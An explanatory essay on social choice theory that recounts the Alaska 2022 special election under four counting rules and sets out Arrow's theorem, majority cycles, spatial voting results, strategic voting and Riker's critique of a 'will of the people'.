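# Election results and the will of the people: how voting rules combine individual preferences

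## From individual preferences to an election result

An election uses a rule to turn many people's votes into one result, such as a winning candidate, a division of seats, or a yes or no to a proposal. There are many such rules, and social choice theory compares them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *Social Choice Theory*, describes the field as the study of collective decision procedures. Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered it in eighteenth-century France, and supporters of the two ways of counting votes that they defended still disagree over which is better.

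In voting theory, a preference is one person's ordering of the options from better to worse. Theorists normally assume that the ordering covers every option and that it is transitive, meaning that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The ordering doesn't show how strongly a person prefers one option to another, so someone who slightly prefers A to B and someone who loathes B may have the same preference. The list of every voter's ordering is called the preference profile.

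A voting rule is a procedure that turns a set of ballots into a result. Ballots are an imperfect record of voters' preferences. A ballot that allows only one cross doesn't record what the voter thinks of the other candidates, and voters sometimes have reasons to mark something other than their true ordering. Still, theorists often treat the ballots as if they were the profile, the list of every voter's preference ordering, because the rule can then be described simply as a function. The encyclopedia writes a profile as ⟨R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ⟩, with one ordering for each of n voters, and a rule as a function F that assigns a collective ordering to each profile. The result therefore depends on both the profile and F, so a change in F can change the winner even if every voter's ordering stays the same.

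### The will of the people

In December 2024, a recount in Alaska showed that a referendum to repeal the state's voting system had failed by 743 votes out of 321,203, or about a quarter of one percent. Lieutenant Governor Nancy Dahlstrom said that the outcome "reflects the will of the majority of Alaskan voters" (Alaska Lieutenant Governor's Office, *Lieutenant Governor Nancy Dahlstrom Announces Completion of Ballot Measure 2 Recount*, 2024). With only two options on the ballot, it is fairly clear that the phrase means more people marked one than the other.

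Other politicians apply the idea of a popular will more loosely. Mary Peltola (2026), in *We won*, announced her election to the US Senate by writing that Alaskans had made their voices heard "loud and clear" for change. In a count five days earlier, just under half of the voters (49.84 percent) had made her their first choice, as Percival (2026) reported in *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*. According to the headline of Reporter's *Janša* (2026), Slovenia's prime minister, Janez Janša, promised after a set of referendums in October 2026 that the government would respect the will of the people. Albin Kurti, the acting prime minister of Kosovo, went further after the election of June 2026, in which his party came first with 53 of the 120 seats in parliament. In a statement carried by KosovaPress' *Kurti*, he told all the parties to act in line with the civic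 will expressed in the election.

Each of these statements attributes a single preference or intention to the people as a whole, which is what "public will" means in the debate. Some philosophers and political scientists hold that a public will exists and that voting, done properly, can reveal it. Others think an election result is only what a particular rule produces from individual preferences. A third position is that citizens have good reason to accept the result even if no public will lies behind it, for instance because the procedure was fair to them. Alaska offers a concrete case, since the state has published the rankings from one close election and anyone can count them again.

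### The Alaska special election of August 2022

Don Young, Alaska's US House representative since 1973, died in March 2022 (Ballotpedia, *United States House of Representatives special election in Alaska, 2022*). The state filled the vacancy under a system that voters had approved in 2020. All candidates run in one open primary, where each voter picks one, and the top four advance to a general election, where voters rank as many as they like. Four candidates advanced in June, but Al Gross, an independent, then withdrew. That left Peltola, a Democrat and former state legislator; Sarah Palin, a Republican and former governor and vice-presidential candidate; and Nick Begich, a Republican from a prominent Alaskan political family.

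After the vote on 16 August, election officials released the cast vote record, a file of the rankings on every scanned ballot. The file omits ballots that officials counted only by hand, according to the Alaska Division of Elections' *2022 Special General Election for U.S. Representative* (2022). Graham-Squire and McCune (2022) built the table below from this file in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, treating ambiguous ballots so that the totals matched the official ones. Clelland (2023) processed the file independently in *Ranked Choice Voting and Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* and got the same numbers.

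| First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Ballots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begich | Palin | Peltola | 27,053 |
| Begich | Peltola | Palin | 15,467 |
| Begich | none | none | 11,290 |
| Palin | Begich | Peltola | 34,049 |
| Palin | Peltola | Begich | 3,652 |
| Palin | none | none | 21,272 |
| Peltola | Begich | Palin | 47,407 |
| Peltola | Palin | Begich | 4,645 |
| Peltola | none | none | 23,747 |
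| **Total** | | | **188,582** |

Voters can rank three candidates in fifteen ways if they may leave blanks: three ways with one name, six with two and six with three. The table has nine rows because it counts each two-name ballot with the three-name ballot that starts with the same two names in the same order. This loses no information about the ranking, since the missing candidate can only come last. The rows marked "none" include some ballots that name more than one candidate. Of the 11,290 Begich ballots there, Ballotpedia lists 47 on which the voter gave several candidates the same rank.

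### Four counts of the same ballots

Under **plurality rule**, also called first past the post, the candidate with the most first choices wins, even without a majority. The count uses only the first column of the table. Peltola had 75,799 first choices (40.19 percent), Palin 58,973 (31.27 percent) and Begich 53,810 (28.53 percent), so Peltola wins by almost 17,000 votes.

Under **instant-runoff voting**, which Alaska used and Americans often call ranked-choice voting, voters rank the candidates. If nobody has a majority of first choices, officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest and transfer each of those ballots to the next candidate named on it. They repeat this until one candidate has a majority of the ballots still in the count. No candidate reached 94,292 votes, a majority of all the ballots. Begich had the fewest first choices, 5,163 behind Palin, so officials eliminated him.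 Of the Begich ballots, 27,053 went to Palin, 15,467 went to Peltola, and 11,290 left the count because they had no usable next choice. Peltola won the seat with 91,266 votes to Palin's 86,026.

Clelland points out that Peltola's 51.48 percent majority is a share of the ballots that remained in the final round. She had 48.40 percent of all 188,582 ballots. The count also used second choices only from Begich's supporters. It did not use the second choices on the 34,049 ballots that ranked Palin first and Begich second, or on the 47,407 that ranked Peltola first and Begich second, because Palin and Peltola were both still in the race when the count ended.

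**Head-to-head comparison** uses those rankings. For each pair of candidates, the counter finds how many ballots rank one above the other, treating any ranked candidate as above an unranked one. Begich is above Peltola on 87,859 ballots: the 53,810 with Begich first and the 34,049 that run Palin, Begich, Peltola. Peltola is above Begich on 79,451 ballots (75,799 plus 3,652). Begich is above Palin on 101,217 ballots (53,810 plus 47,407), and Palin is above Begich on 63,618. A candidate who beats every rival head-to-head is a **Condorcet winner**. Begich was the Condorcet winner in this election, but officials eliminated him first.

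Begich's win over Peltola also fell short of a majority of all ballots, at 46.6 percent, because 21,272 voters ranked only Palin and so expressed no preference between the other two.

The **Borda count** awards a candidate one point for each rival ranked below them on each ballot, and the highest total wins. With three candidates a first place is worth two points and a second place one. If unranked candidates stand below ranked ones and earn nothing from each other, the totals are:

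- Begich: 2 × 53,810 + 81,456 = 189,076
- Peltola: 2 × 75,799 + 19,119 = 170,717
- Palin: 2 × 58,973 + 31,698 = 149,644

Each Borda point corresponds to one vote in a head-to-head comparison, so Begich's total also equals his votes in the two comparisons, 87,859 plus 101,217. The totals depend on the convention for counting blanks. For example, giving half a point to each of the two unranked candidates on a single-name ballot raises all three scores but does not change their order.

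| Rule | Winner | Deciding count |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality rule | Peltola | 75,799 first choices, against 58,973 and 53,810 |
| Instant-runoff voting | Peltola | 91,266 to 86,026 over Palin |
| Head-to-head comparison | Begich | 87,859 to 79,451 over Peltola; 101,217 to 63,618 over Palin |
| Borda count | Begich | 189,076 points, against 170,717 and 149,644 |

The counts disagree because Begich was the first choice of the fewest voters but the second choice of by far the most. He was the second choice of 81,456 voters, compared with 31,698 for Palin and 19,119 for Peltola. A count that starts from first choices puts him last, while a count that uses whole rankings puts him first. Such disagreement is rare in American elections that use rankings, but one clear case is enough to raise the question of which count, if any, should be called the public will.

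Hyman, Otis and colleagues (2023), in *A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting*, defend the official outcome. (Two of the four work for FairVote, which campaigns for ranked-choice voting.) They argue that both methods are forms of majority rule that differ over whose ballots should count in each pairing. A head-to-head comparison counts every voter's preference on every pair, whereas an instant runoff leaves out a voter's preference between two candidates while someone that voter likes better is still a serious contender. Hyman and colleagues compare this to a party primary, where Republicans pick their candidate without help from Democrats, and so see nothing wrong with not counting what Peltola's supporters thought of the two Republicans. The argument works less well for Palin's supporters, whose lower rankings did not count between Begich and Peltola even though this was a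 general election to choose their representative too. Hyman and colleagues grant that their case depends on facts about the political context that the rankings don't contain.

The result can also be read by party. Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, complained that 60 percent of Alaskans had voted for a Republican and a Democrat had won anyway. Sherman (2022), in *How Tom Cotton misleads about ranked choice voting in Alaska*, rated the complaint mostly false. Palin and Begich together did receive 59.8 percent of first choices, but Cotton counted a vote for one Republican as a vote for either, and only about half of the 53,810 voters who put Begich first ranked Palin next. The table still gives Cotton some support, because more voters preferred Begich to Peltola than the reverse, though Palin had no such lead over Peltola.

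### What a recount of fixed ballots can show

All four counts use the same ballots, but voters might have marked them differently under another rule. In a plurality election, a Begich supporter who expected him to finish third would have had a reason to vote for Palin or Peltola instead, and the number who would have done so can't be determined from the rankings.

The difficulty is greater for rules that ask voters for something other than a ranking. Approval voting lets each person vote for as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most votes wins. To estimate the result under approval voting, Clelland had to guess how many people would also have voted for their second choice. Depending on the guess, Begich's total ranges from 53,810 to 135,266, Palin's from 58,973 to 90,671, and Peltola's from 75,799 to 94,918, so any of the three could have won. If the same share of every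 group had approved their second choice, that share would have had to be a little more than a third for Begich to win. Voters in Fargo and St. Louis have used their extra approvals sparingly, so Clelland thought a Peltola win more likely.

Blank rankings are another weak point, though less serious than they first appear. Palin publicly rejected the system and told the press that she had ranked only herself, and 21,272 of her voters, over a third, also ranked only her. They may well have had a preference between Begich and Peltola, but about 70 percent of them would have had to prefer Peltola to reverse Begich's lead of 8,408. Among the Palin voters who did mark a second choice, 90 percent chose Begich.

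The candidates might also have been different. Sherman notes that Palin might have beaten Begich in a traditional party primary, in which case the August rankings suggest that Peltola would have beaten Palin in the general election. Voting rules include how candidates get on the ballot, and candidates respond to those rules. In 2026, Alaskans voted again to keep their system. Percival reports that critics complained at the time that longshots were advancing from the primary and stronger candidates were withdrawing after it.

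Alaska's regular election for the same seat in November 2022 had the same three candidates, plus a Libertarian who was eliminated early. Peltola won again, and this time she was also the Condorcet winner, with about 55 percent against each Republican. In Clelland's comparison, the share of Peltola's voters who ranked Begich above Palin fell from 62 percent in August to 42 percent in November. The share of Begich's transferred ballots that went to Palin rose from about 64 to 85 percent. More people voted in November, so some of the shift may come from a different electorate rather than changed minds. Either way, the August table reliably records what 188,582 people marked on one day under one set of rules, but it is a much less reliable guide to what they would have done under different rules.

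### Majority cycles

In Alaska, the head-to-head comparisons gave a consistent order, with Begich over Peltola, Peltola over Palin, and Begich over Palin. Condorcet found that such comparisons don't always give a consistent order. Pierre Lemieux illustrated the problem on Econlib in August 2021, when polls showed that nearly two-thirds of American adults agreed with a withdrawal from Afghanistan. He imagined an electorate of three equal groups choosing whether to keep the present policy of modest support, escalate the war, or end it.

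| Share of voters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Keep | Escalate | End |
| One third | Escalate | End | Keep |
| One third | End | Keep | Escalate |

Each of these orderings is reasonable. The people in the middle row, for example, want to fight properly or get out, so they like the present policy least. Yet two thirds of people prefer keeping the policy to escalating, two thirds prefer escalating to ending the war, and two thirds prefer ending the war to keeping the policy. This is a **majority cycle**, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. There is no Condorcet winner, because every option loses to another by two to one.

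Although every voter here has transitive preferences, the majority does not. Lemieux concludes that the electorate does not know what "it" wants, and that a poll with two thirds for withdrawal cannot settle the matter, since two thirds of the same people might prefer a bigger war to withdrawal. Switching to another rule does not help in this example. Each option has one third of the first choices, one third of the second and one third of the last, so plurality rule and the Borda count both produce a three-way tie, and an instant runoff has no single option with the fewest first choices to eliminate. Any rule that treats the voters alike and the options alike must leave these three tied, because the voters' rankings provide no basis for distinguishing them.

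## The theorems behind the doubt about a public will

A majority cycle shows that head-to-head comparison can fail to put three options in order. Condorcet, Borda and several later writers looked for a better method by devising particular rules and studying how they behaved. The economist Kenneth Arrow instead listed some properties that a reasonable rule ought to have and proved that no rule has all of them when there are three or more options. The political scientist William Riker and others who doubt that there is a public will for elections to find rely on this theorem, and on later ones about majority voting over policies and about strategic voting, which means casting a ballot that differs from one's true preference to get a better result.

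### Arrow's conditions

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that produce a whole collective ordering of the options, not only a winner. Suppose there are at least three options. Write x Rᵢ y if voter i thinks x at least as good as y, and x Pᵢ y if i strictly prefers x. R and P without a subscript stand for the collective versions that the rule F derives from the profile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions on F:

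- **Unrestricted domain.** F gives a result for every possible list of n individual orderings. There are 13 ways to order three options if ties count, so with three voters F has to handle 13³ = 2,197 profiles.
- **Collective ordering.** For every profile, R is complete (x R y or y R x, or both, for every pair) and transitive (if x R y and y R z, then x R z).
- **Pareto condition.** If x Pᵢ y for every voter i, then x P y. When everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the collective ordering.
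- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The collective ordering of x and y depends only on how voters order x and y. If every voter orders that pair the same way in two profiles, then R orders the pair the same way in both, however much the voters' other opinions differ.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no voter d such that, for every profile and every pair, x P_d y implies x P y.

No F satisfies all five. Any four of them are compatible, though, and each rule below breaks only the condition next to it.

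| Rule | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|
| Head-to-head majority comparison | Collective ordering, because of majority cycles |
| Borda count | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |
| Copy the ordering of one fixed voter | Non-dictatorship |
| Use the same fixed ordering whatever people vote | Pareto condition |
| Head-to-head majority comparison, for an odd number of voters, when only strict single-peaked orderings can occur | Unrestricted domain |

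(Preferences are single-peaked when the options lie on a line and each voter has one best point and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side.)

Independence, the least familiar of the five, requires that the order of two candidates not depend on where voters rank a third. The Borda count violates it, as the Alaska ballots of August 2022 show. Begich had 189,076 Borda points to Peltola's 170,717. Suppose 20,000 of the 47,407 voters who ranked Peltola first, Begich second and Palin third had put Begich last instead, and no other ballots had changed. Those voters would still prefer Peltola to Begich. But Begich would drop to 169,076 points, Palin would rise to 169,644, and Peltola would win with the same 170,717. The head-to-head count between Peltola and Begich, which Begich won 87,859 to 79,451, would not change.

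F also uses only voters' orderings. Arrow left out how strongly people feel because he saw no meaningful way to add one person's strength of feeling to another's. Critics have attacked that choice, and the independence condition even more, but the proof is not in dispute.

### Why one voter ends up deciding

The proof uses groups of voters that can force a result. A group is decisive for x over y if the collective ordering ranks x above y whenever all the group's members do, regardless of how other voters rank them. By the Pareto condition, the group of all voters is decisive for every pair. The rest of the proof shrinks that group in two steps.

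**A group that prevails on one pair is decisive on all of them.** Suppose there is a profile in which everyone in group G prefers x to y, everyone outside G prefers y to x, and the collective ordering puts x on top. By independence, G gets its way whenever the two camps line up like that on x and y. Now bring in a third option, z. Let the members of G order the options x, y, z, and let everyone else put y above both x and z. Then:

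1. x P y, because G prevails on that pair.
2. y P z, because everyone prefers y to z (Pareto).
3. x P z, by transitivity.

In this profile, people outside G may order x and z however they like. By independence, the collective ordering of x and z depends only on how individuals order those two options, so G is decisive for x over z. A mirror-image argument, in which everyone puts z above x, makes G decisive for z over y. Repeating these two steps covers every pair, including y over x.

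**A decisive group of two or more contains a smaller decisive group.** Split G into two parts, A and B, and let C be everyone else. The orderings the proof needs are those in Lemieux's example of the war:

- A: keep, escalate, end
- B: escalate, end, keep
- C: end, keep, escalate

Everyone in A and B prefers escalating to ending the war, and together they are decisive, so the collective ordering puts "escalate" above "end". If it also puts "keep" above "end", then A has prevailed alone, since B and C both prefer "end", and by the first step A is decisive for everything. Otherwise, "end" is at least as good as "keep", and since "escalate" is above "end", transitivity puts "escalate" above "keep". Only B has that preference, so B has prevailed alone and is decisive.

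Either way, a smaller group is decisive. Because the number of voters is finite, repeating the split eventually leaves a decisive group of one person. That person is a dictator, which the last condition forbids.

This argument doesn't depend on the sizes of A, B and C or on majority voting. The cycle in the war example therefore reflects a broader problem, because any rule that satisfies the other conditions has to deal with the same three orderings.

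The second step relies heavily on transitivity, which suggests weakening that condition. In 1969 the economist Amartya Sen showed that the other four conditions are compatible with a collective relation whose strict preferences are transitive but whose ties are not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few people have found this a way out because the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that every such rule creates an oligarchy, of which Arrow's dictator is the one-member case. An oligarchy is a group that always gets its way when its members agree, and each member can block any strict collective preference that goes against their own.

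### Dividing a dollar

The first condition requires a rule to handle any profile, but people's preferences might be less varied in practice. Arrow pointed out that if everyone cares only about their own consumption, the rule need handle only profiles of that kind. This restriction doesn't help majority voting. If three people divide a dollar by majority vote and each wants as much as possible, any division loses to another that gives two of them more.

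| Division | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Who prefers it to the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | |
| Second | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | Voters 1 and 2 |
| Third | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Voters 2 and 3 |
| Fourth | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | Voters 1 and 3 |
| Back to the start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Voters 1 and 2 |

Nobody in the table changes their mind or makes a mistake, and no other division would end the cycle, because in any division somebody has a positive share that the other two can take and split between them. With a hundred people, the other ninety-nine can do the same to anyone who has a share, so even a rule requiring 99 votes out of 100 leaves every division open to defeat. *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control* (Ingham 2013) quotes the political theorist Ian Shapiro applying this to tax policy, where there is "undoubtedly a potential coalition to upset every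 conceivable status quo".

When majority preferences form a cycle, the order of the votes can settle the result. In the war example, suppose the first vote is between keeping the policy and escalating, and the winner then faces ending the war. Keeping the policy wins the first vote and loses the second, so the war ends. If the first vote is between escalating and ending the war, escalating wins and then loses to keeping the policy. If the first vote is between keeping the policy and ending the war, ending the war wins and then loses to escalating. In each case the option that enters last wins, so whoever sets the order can get any of the three results without changing anyone's preferences. This is the simplest case of **agenda control**, the power to decide which options people vote on and in what order. Arrow later gave this kind of dependence as his reason for requiring a transitive collective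 ordering, which makes the choice independent of the path that leads to it.

### Policies that vary in several ways

With three options, an agenda setter can choose among three results. Budgets and laws offer far more options, and the theorems about them start from a reassuring case. Suppose the choice is a single tax rate and every voter has single-peaked preferences, so that a voter whose ideal is 20 percent prefers 25 to 30. Duncan Black, a Scottish economist, proved in 1948 that with an odd number of voters there is then no cycle, and the median voter's ideal rate is the Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats every other rate. If someone proposes a higher rate, the median voter and everyone who wants a lower rate than the median voter will vote against it, and they are a majority. The same argument applies to a lower rate, with the sides reversed.

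It takes only one more dimension to upset this. Let each option be a point in a plane, such as the amounts to spend on schools and on roads, and let each voter prefer whichever of two points is closer to their ideal point. Charles Plott worked out in 1967 when some point x* can withstand every majority. As McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980), in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, restate the theorem, it assumes a finite number of voters with smooth preferences, at most one of whom has x* as an ideal point. No majority then wants to move a little way from x* if and only if all the other voters can form pairs that pull in exactly opposite directions. In symbols, for each pair α and β,

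∇U_α(x*) = −k ∇U_β(x*) for some k > 0,

where ∇U_α(x*) is the direction in which voter α would most like to move from x*. When voters care only about distance, the two ideal points in each pair must lie on a straight line through x*, on opposite sides of it.

The pairing requirement depends on the limit of one voter at x*. If two of five voters share the ideal point x*, the other three need not pair off. It is enough that they don't all lie on one side of x*, because any majority against x* would need all three.

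Otherwise the condition is very hard to meet. For three voters with different ideal points, it means that all three points lie on one line. Ingham notes that even where a Condorcet winner exists, an arbitrarily small change in people's preferences can remove it. This is because extra dimensions give people more to trade. Someone who cares mostly about schools will compromise on roads, someone else will do the reverse, and together they can usually find a change that a majority likes.

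In a 1976 paper, Richard McKelvey studied majority voting among people who prefer policies closer to their own ideal. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), he assumed only that preferences are continuous and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. He showed that, except under extremely restrictive conditions, nearly all policies belong to a single majority cycle. A chain of policies, each of which a majority prefers to the one before, therefore leads from almost any policy to almost any other.

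A council of three is enough to show this. Ada wants to spend 10 million on schools and 10 million on roads, Ben wants 14 and 10, and Cleo wants 10 and 14. Each votes for whichever budget is closer to their ideal. The council starts with 11 million for schools and 11 million for roads, and the chair puts four proposals to the vote in turn.

| Budget (schools, roads) | Ada's distance | Ben's distance | Cleo's distance | Who prefers it to the row above |
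|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11, 11 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 3.16 | |
| 12.9, 12.9 | 4.10 | 3.10 | 3.10 | Ben and Cleo |
| 12.9, 7.2 | 4.03 | 3.01 | 7.39 | Ada and Ben |
| 7.2, 7.2 | 3.96 | 7.35 | 7.35 | Ada and Cleo |
| 16.7, 16.7 | 9.48 | 7.22 | 7.22 | Ben and Cleo |

Each proposal wins by two votes to one. The council ends up spending 16.7 million on each item, which all three members like much less than the budget they began with. Such a result is "Pareto dominated", and McKelvey's theorem implies that an agenda setter can generally reach even results like this. The setter must be able to stop the voting there, since a motion to return to 11 and 11 would pass unanimously.

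McKelvey noted that an agenda setter must know everyone's preferences, and that everyone must vote according to them each time. If Ben and Cleo could foresee the fourth vote, they would have good reason to reject the first proposal. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, also explains a geometrical limit, using a circle called the yolk. The yolk is the smallest circle that meets every line with no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side, and it marks the middle of the electorate. If its radius is r, one majority vote can move policy at most 2r further from the centre. The council's yolk is large compared with the members' disagreements (r is about 1.2 million), so four votes take the budget a long way out. When the yolk is small, the agenda setter needs a great many votes to move policy far from the centre, and the proposals have to jump back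 and forth across the whole range of policies. Feld, Grofman and Miller conclude that plausible agendas will probably lead to something near the centre, since majorities move toward it much more easily than away from it.

This changes what McKelvey's result implies about a public will. It will nearly always be false that the majority wants one exact budget, because some majority would prefer another. But it may still be true that the majority wants a budget within a certain region, and the smaller the yolk, the more precisely that region can be specified.

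### Strategic voting

All the results so far assume that vote counters know what people prefer, but elections collect only ballots. Elections also usually need only one winner, as Demuynck (2026) observes in *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem*, so requiring a full collective ordering may seem excessive. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that a similar difficulty remains without that requirement.

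Let f be a rule that takes a profile and picks one option. Endriss (2023), in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*, states the theorem for three or more options. Suppose that:

- f always picks exactly one winner, without using chance;
- every option wins for at least one profile;
- no voter can ever gain by misreporting. In symbols, there is no profile, voter i and false ordering Rᵢ′ such that f(R₁, …, Rᵢ′, …, Rₙ) Pᵢ f(R₁, …, Rᵢ, …, Rₙ).

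Then f is a dictatorship, meaning that the winner is always the favourite of one fixed voter.

In lecture slides for a Toronto computer science course, Shah shows how a voter can gain by misreporting a ranking under the Borda count. Three voters rank four options. Voters 1 and 2 rank them b, a, c, d, and voter 3 ranks them a, b, c, d. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, b beats a by 8 points to 7. If voter 3 instead pretends to like b least and submits a, c, d, b, then b falls to 6 points and a, voter 3's true first choice, wins with 7. Shah also quotes Borda's answer to critics, that the scheme was "intended only for honest men".

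The same trick would have worked on a larger scale in Alaska. The 20,000 Peltola voters in the earlier example could have moved Begich from second place to last without thinking any less of him, and under the Borda count that would have elected Peltola. Alaska used an instant runoff, under which a different group could have gained by misreporting their preferences. Begich was eliminated first, 5,163 first choices behind Palin. If 2,582 of the 34,049 voters who ranked Palin, Begich, Peltola had put Begich first, Palin would have been eliminated instead by a single vote, and Begich would have beaten Peltola in the final round. Those voters would have got their second choice, Begich, instead of their third, Peltola.

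The theorem is about what one voter can do, and no Palin supporter could have changed the winner alone. But if 2,581 of those voters had already switched, Palin would have led Begich by one vote, and any one of the remaining voters who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola third could have switched and made Begich the winner instead of Peltola. The theorem shows that every rule that meets the first two conditions and is not a dictatorship has some profile in which one voter can get a preferred winner by misreporting their ranking.

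Changing the type of ballot doesn't avoid the problem. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved a more general theorem that also covers systems in which people score the options, approve of several or vote in stages. If such a system has three or more possible outcomes, no element of chance and no dictator, then for some preferences a voter's best vote depends on how others vote, which the voter has to guess.

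The theorem has narrow but important exceptions. With two options, nobody can gain under majority rule by voting for the one they like less. If officials draw one ballot at random and elect its first choice, every voter should name their true favourite, though few people would want to elect a government that way. Campbell and Kelly found that if voters rank the options without ties, and every set of rankings that can arise has a Condorcet winner, then choosing that winner is the only strategy-proof rule apart from dictatorship.

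Endriss notes that if people vote strategically, the winner may not represent their wishes at all. This worry is separate from Arrow's. Even if voters' true preferences did contain a clear public will, officials would have to find it from ballots that some people had reason to fill in insincerely. How much this matters depends on how many voters know enough about everyone else's ballots to vote strategically, which the theorem does not cover.

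### What the theorems leave open

Arrow's first condition requires a rule to work for every possible profile, so one bad profile is enough to disqualify it. If three voters each rank three options without ties, there are 216 possible profiles, and only 12 of them produce a majority cycle. Head-to-head comparison fails the condition because of those 12, even though it orders the options consistently in the other 204. The 12 in 216 is not an estimate of how often cycles occur in real elections, because voters don't pick their rankings at random. Estimating that takes data on real electorates. In Alaska in August 2022, the comparisons gave a consistent order, and Arrow's theorem implies nothing about that profile by itself.

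Plott's and McKelvey's results about policy space do not require every preference profile to be possible. They hold for almost any arrangement of ideal points in a plane, so the claim that a Condorcet winner rarely exists there is much stronger. Their weakness is instead that they concern preferences, not how legislatures behave. Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, report that some scholars read such results as ruling out a science of politics, while others were less alarmed. Miller points out that actual decisions appear fairly stable and predictable.

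One explanation for the stability, which Kenneth Shepsle proposed in 1979, is that legislatures limit what members may propose. Suppose the council of three must vote on schools and roads separately. The median ideal is 10 million for each, so the council adopts Ada's ideal budget, and no change to a single item can defeat it. Ben and Cleo, who form a majority, would both rather spend 12 million on each, but the rule prevents them from proposing that.

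Ingham distinguishes two meanings of "cycle." One is a sequence of events, in which a group adopts one policy after another and returns to the first. The other is a pattern of preferences, in which, for every option, some majority prefers another. A group can have such preferences for years without changing its policy. Researchers have given laboratory committees preferences that produce no Condorcet winner, and the committees have still reached decisions. A policy can therefore last a long time even though, at every moment, a majority would have chosen something else. The experiments don't refute the theorems, because the researchers arranged the preferences so that the theorems would apply.

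## Riker's view: voters can remove governments but cannot state a will

Riker (1920–1993) drew a political conclusion from these theorems in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982). By "populism" he meant a way of interpreting votes, not a kind of party. A populist in this sense believes that what the people as a body want ought to be policy, and that the people are free when their wishes are law. Riker had once believed this, and Pierre Lemieux, in the Cato Institute's *Populist Political Choices Are Meaningless*, quotes him as needing "a score of years of reflection" on Black's and Arrow's work to give it up. He came to hold the view he called liberalism, that voting reveals no public will and that elections are valuable because they let voters remove their rulers.

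### The same preferences, different winners

Riker asked readers to imagine that Zeus knew every voter's true preferences. Zeus still couldn't predict the winner without knowing the voting rule. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2014) retells one of Riker's real cases in *Empirical social choice*, in which scientists ranked possible trajectories for a spacecraft. Two ways of counting the rankings picked one set of trajectories, two others picked a different set, and plurality rule would have picked a third.

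Riker argued that no voting rule can be singled out as the right way to find the public will when there are three or more options, because every rule then breaks some reasonable condition. Arrow had proved this for a short list of conditions. With only two options there is a good case for majority rule. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is then the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and always responds to a voter's change of mind, so that one switch is enough to break a tie. But politics seldom starts with two options. The field has to be narrowed first, and Riker thought that a primary which does this already favours some options over others.

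A more modest answer is that a country could adopt one rule in advance and agree to treat whatever it produces as the public will, while admitting that another country might reasonably choose another rule. Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, calls this the weak form of populism and points out that Riker needed a separate argument against it.

### Results that nobody can check

That argument is about manipulation. Under any of the usual rules, some voters may have voted strategically, legislators may have traded votes, and whoever controlled the agenda may have kept a popular option off it. A politician may also have raised a new issue to split an existing majority, a skill Riker named heresthetic. The ballots don't record any of this. Most elections collect only one mark from each voter, so the ballots don't reveal majority cycles either. Riker concluded that even honest results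 are meaningless "because they cannot be distinguished from manipulated ones".

Several critics think this last step is a plain mistake. Mackie (2009), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*, accepts that any one vote might hide manipulation, but denies that all of them might. He also argues, as a separate factual point, that cycles and manipulation are rare. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy* (Bet On It), accuses Riker of treating anything short of proof as ignorance. Caplan wishes it were meaningless to say that Social Security, the American state pension, is extremely popular, but his best guess is that the claim is true.

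The critics are right to object to "meaningless". But elsewhere, in a passage Kurrild-Klitgaard quotes, Riker made the more careful claim that the result sometimes owes as much to the method as to what people truly want, and that "usually we never know for sure just when". The charge of fallacy doesn't apply to this claim, which is still enough for Riker's political purpose. A politician who tells opponents to give way to the will of the people is relying on one particular result, and knowing that most results are sound doesn't show whether that one is.

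Polls can sometimes provide evidence of a cycle that the official count doesn't show. In the runoff of Romania's 2009 presidential election, which began with eleven candidates, Traian Băsescu beat Mircea Geoană by 50.33 percent to 49.66. Pollsters had also asked voters about other pairs of candidates. From those polls Warren Smith, whose analysis Kurrild-Klitgaard reports, inferred that majorities preferred Crin Antonescu to Băsescu, Băsescu to Geoană, and Geoană to Antonescu. Smith put the probability of at least one cycle among the leading candidates above 99 percent. Riker could cite this as a hidden cycle, and his critics could reply that polls found it. Kurrild-Klitgaard leaves open whether such cases are rare or only rarely observed.

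### Elections as a way of dismissing officials

Riker argued that although election results don't state a popular will, elections give citizens a veto, which he described as "intermittent, sometimes random, even perverse". Voters can remove officials who abuse their power, which gives officials a reason not to. This doesn't require anyone to know what policies the voters wanted. Riker also thought the belief in a public will was dangerous, since it gives rulers a modern version of the divine right of kings. He wanted elections to work alongside other restraints, such as a second legislative chamber and the division of power between national and local government.

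The economist Joseph Schumpeter had reached a similar conclusion forty years earlier, in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). He defined democracy as an arrangement in which people gain the power to decide by competing for votes. Parties compete for office roughly as firms compete for customers, and voters choose between the parties. He thought voters should leave governing to the winners after the election.

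Schumpeter and Riker gave up the idea of a public will for different reasons. Schumpeter doubted that ordinary citizens had definite political opinions, and thought politicians largely manufactured the opinions they then claimed to serve. Ingham notes that Riker's argument would hold even if every voter had well-informed and perfectly consistent preferences, because the problem arises when a voting rule combines them. Educating voters is therefore a weaker answer to Riker than to Schumpeter. But Schumpeter's definition, unlike Riker's, includes politicians who want the votes.

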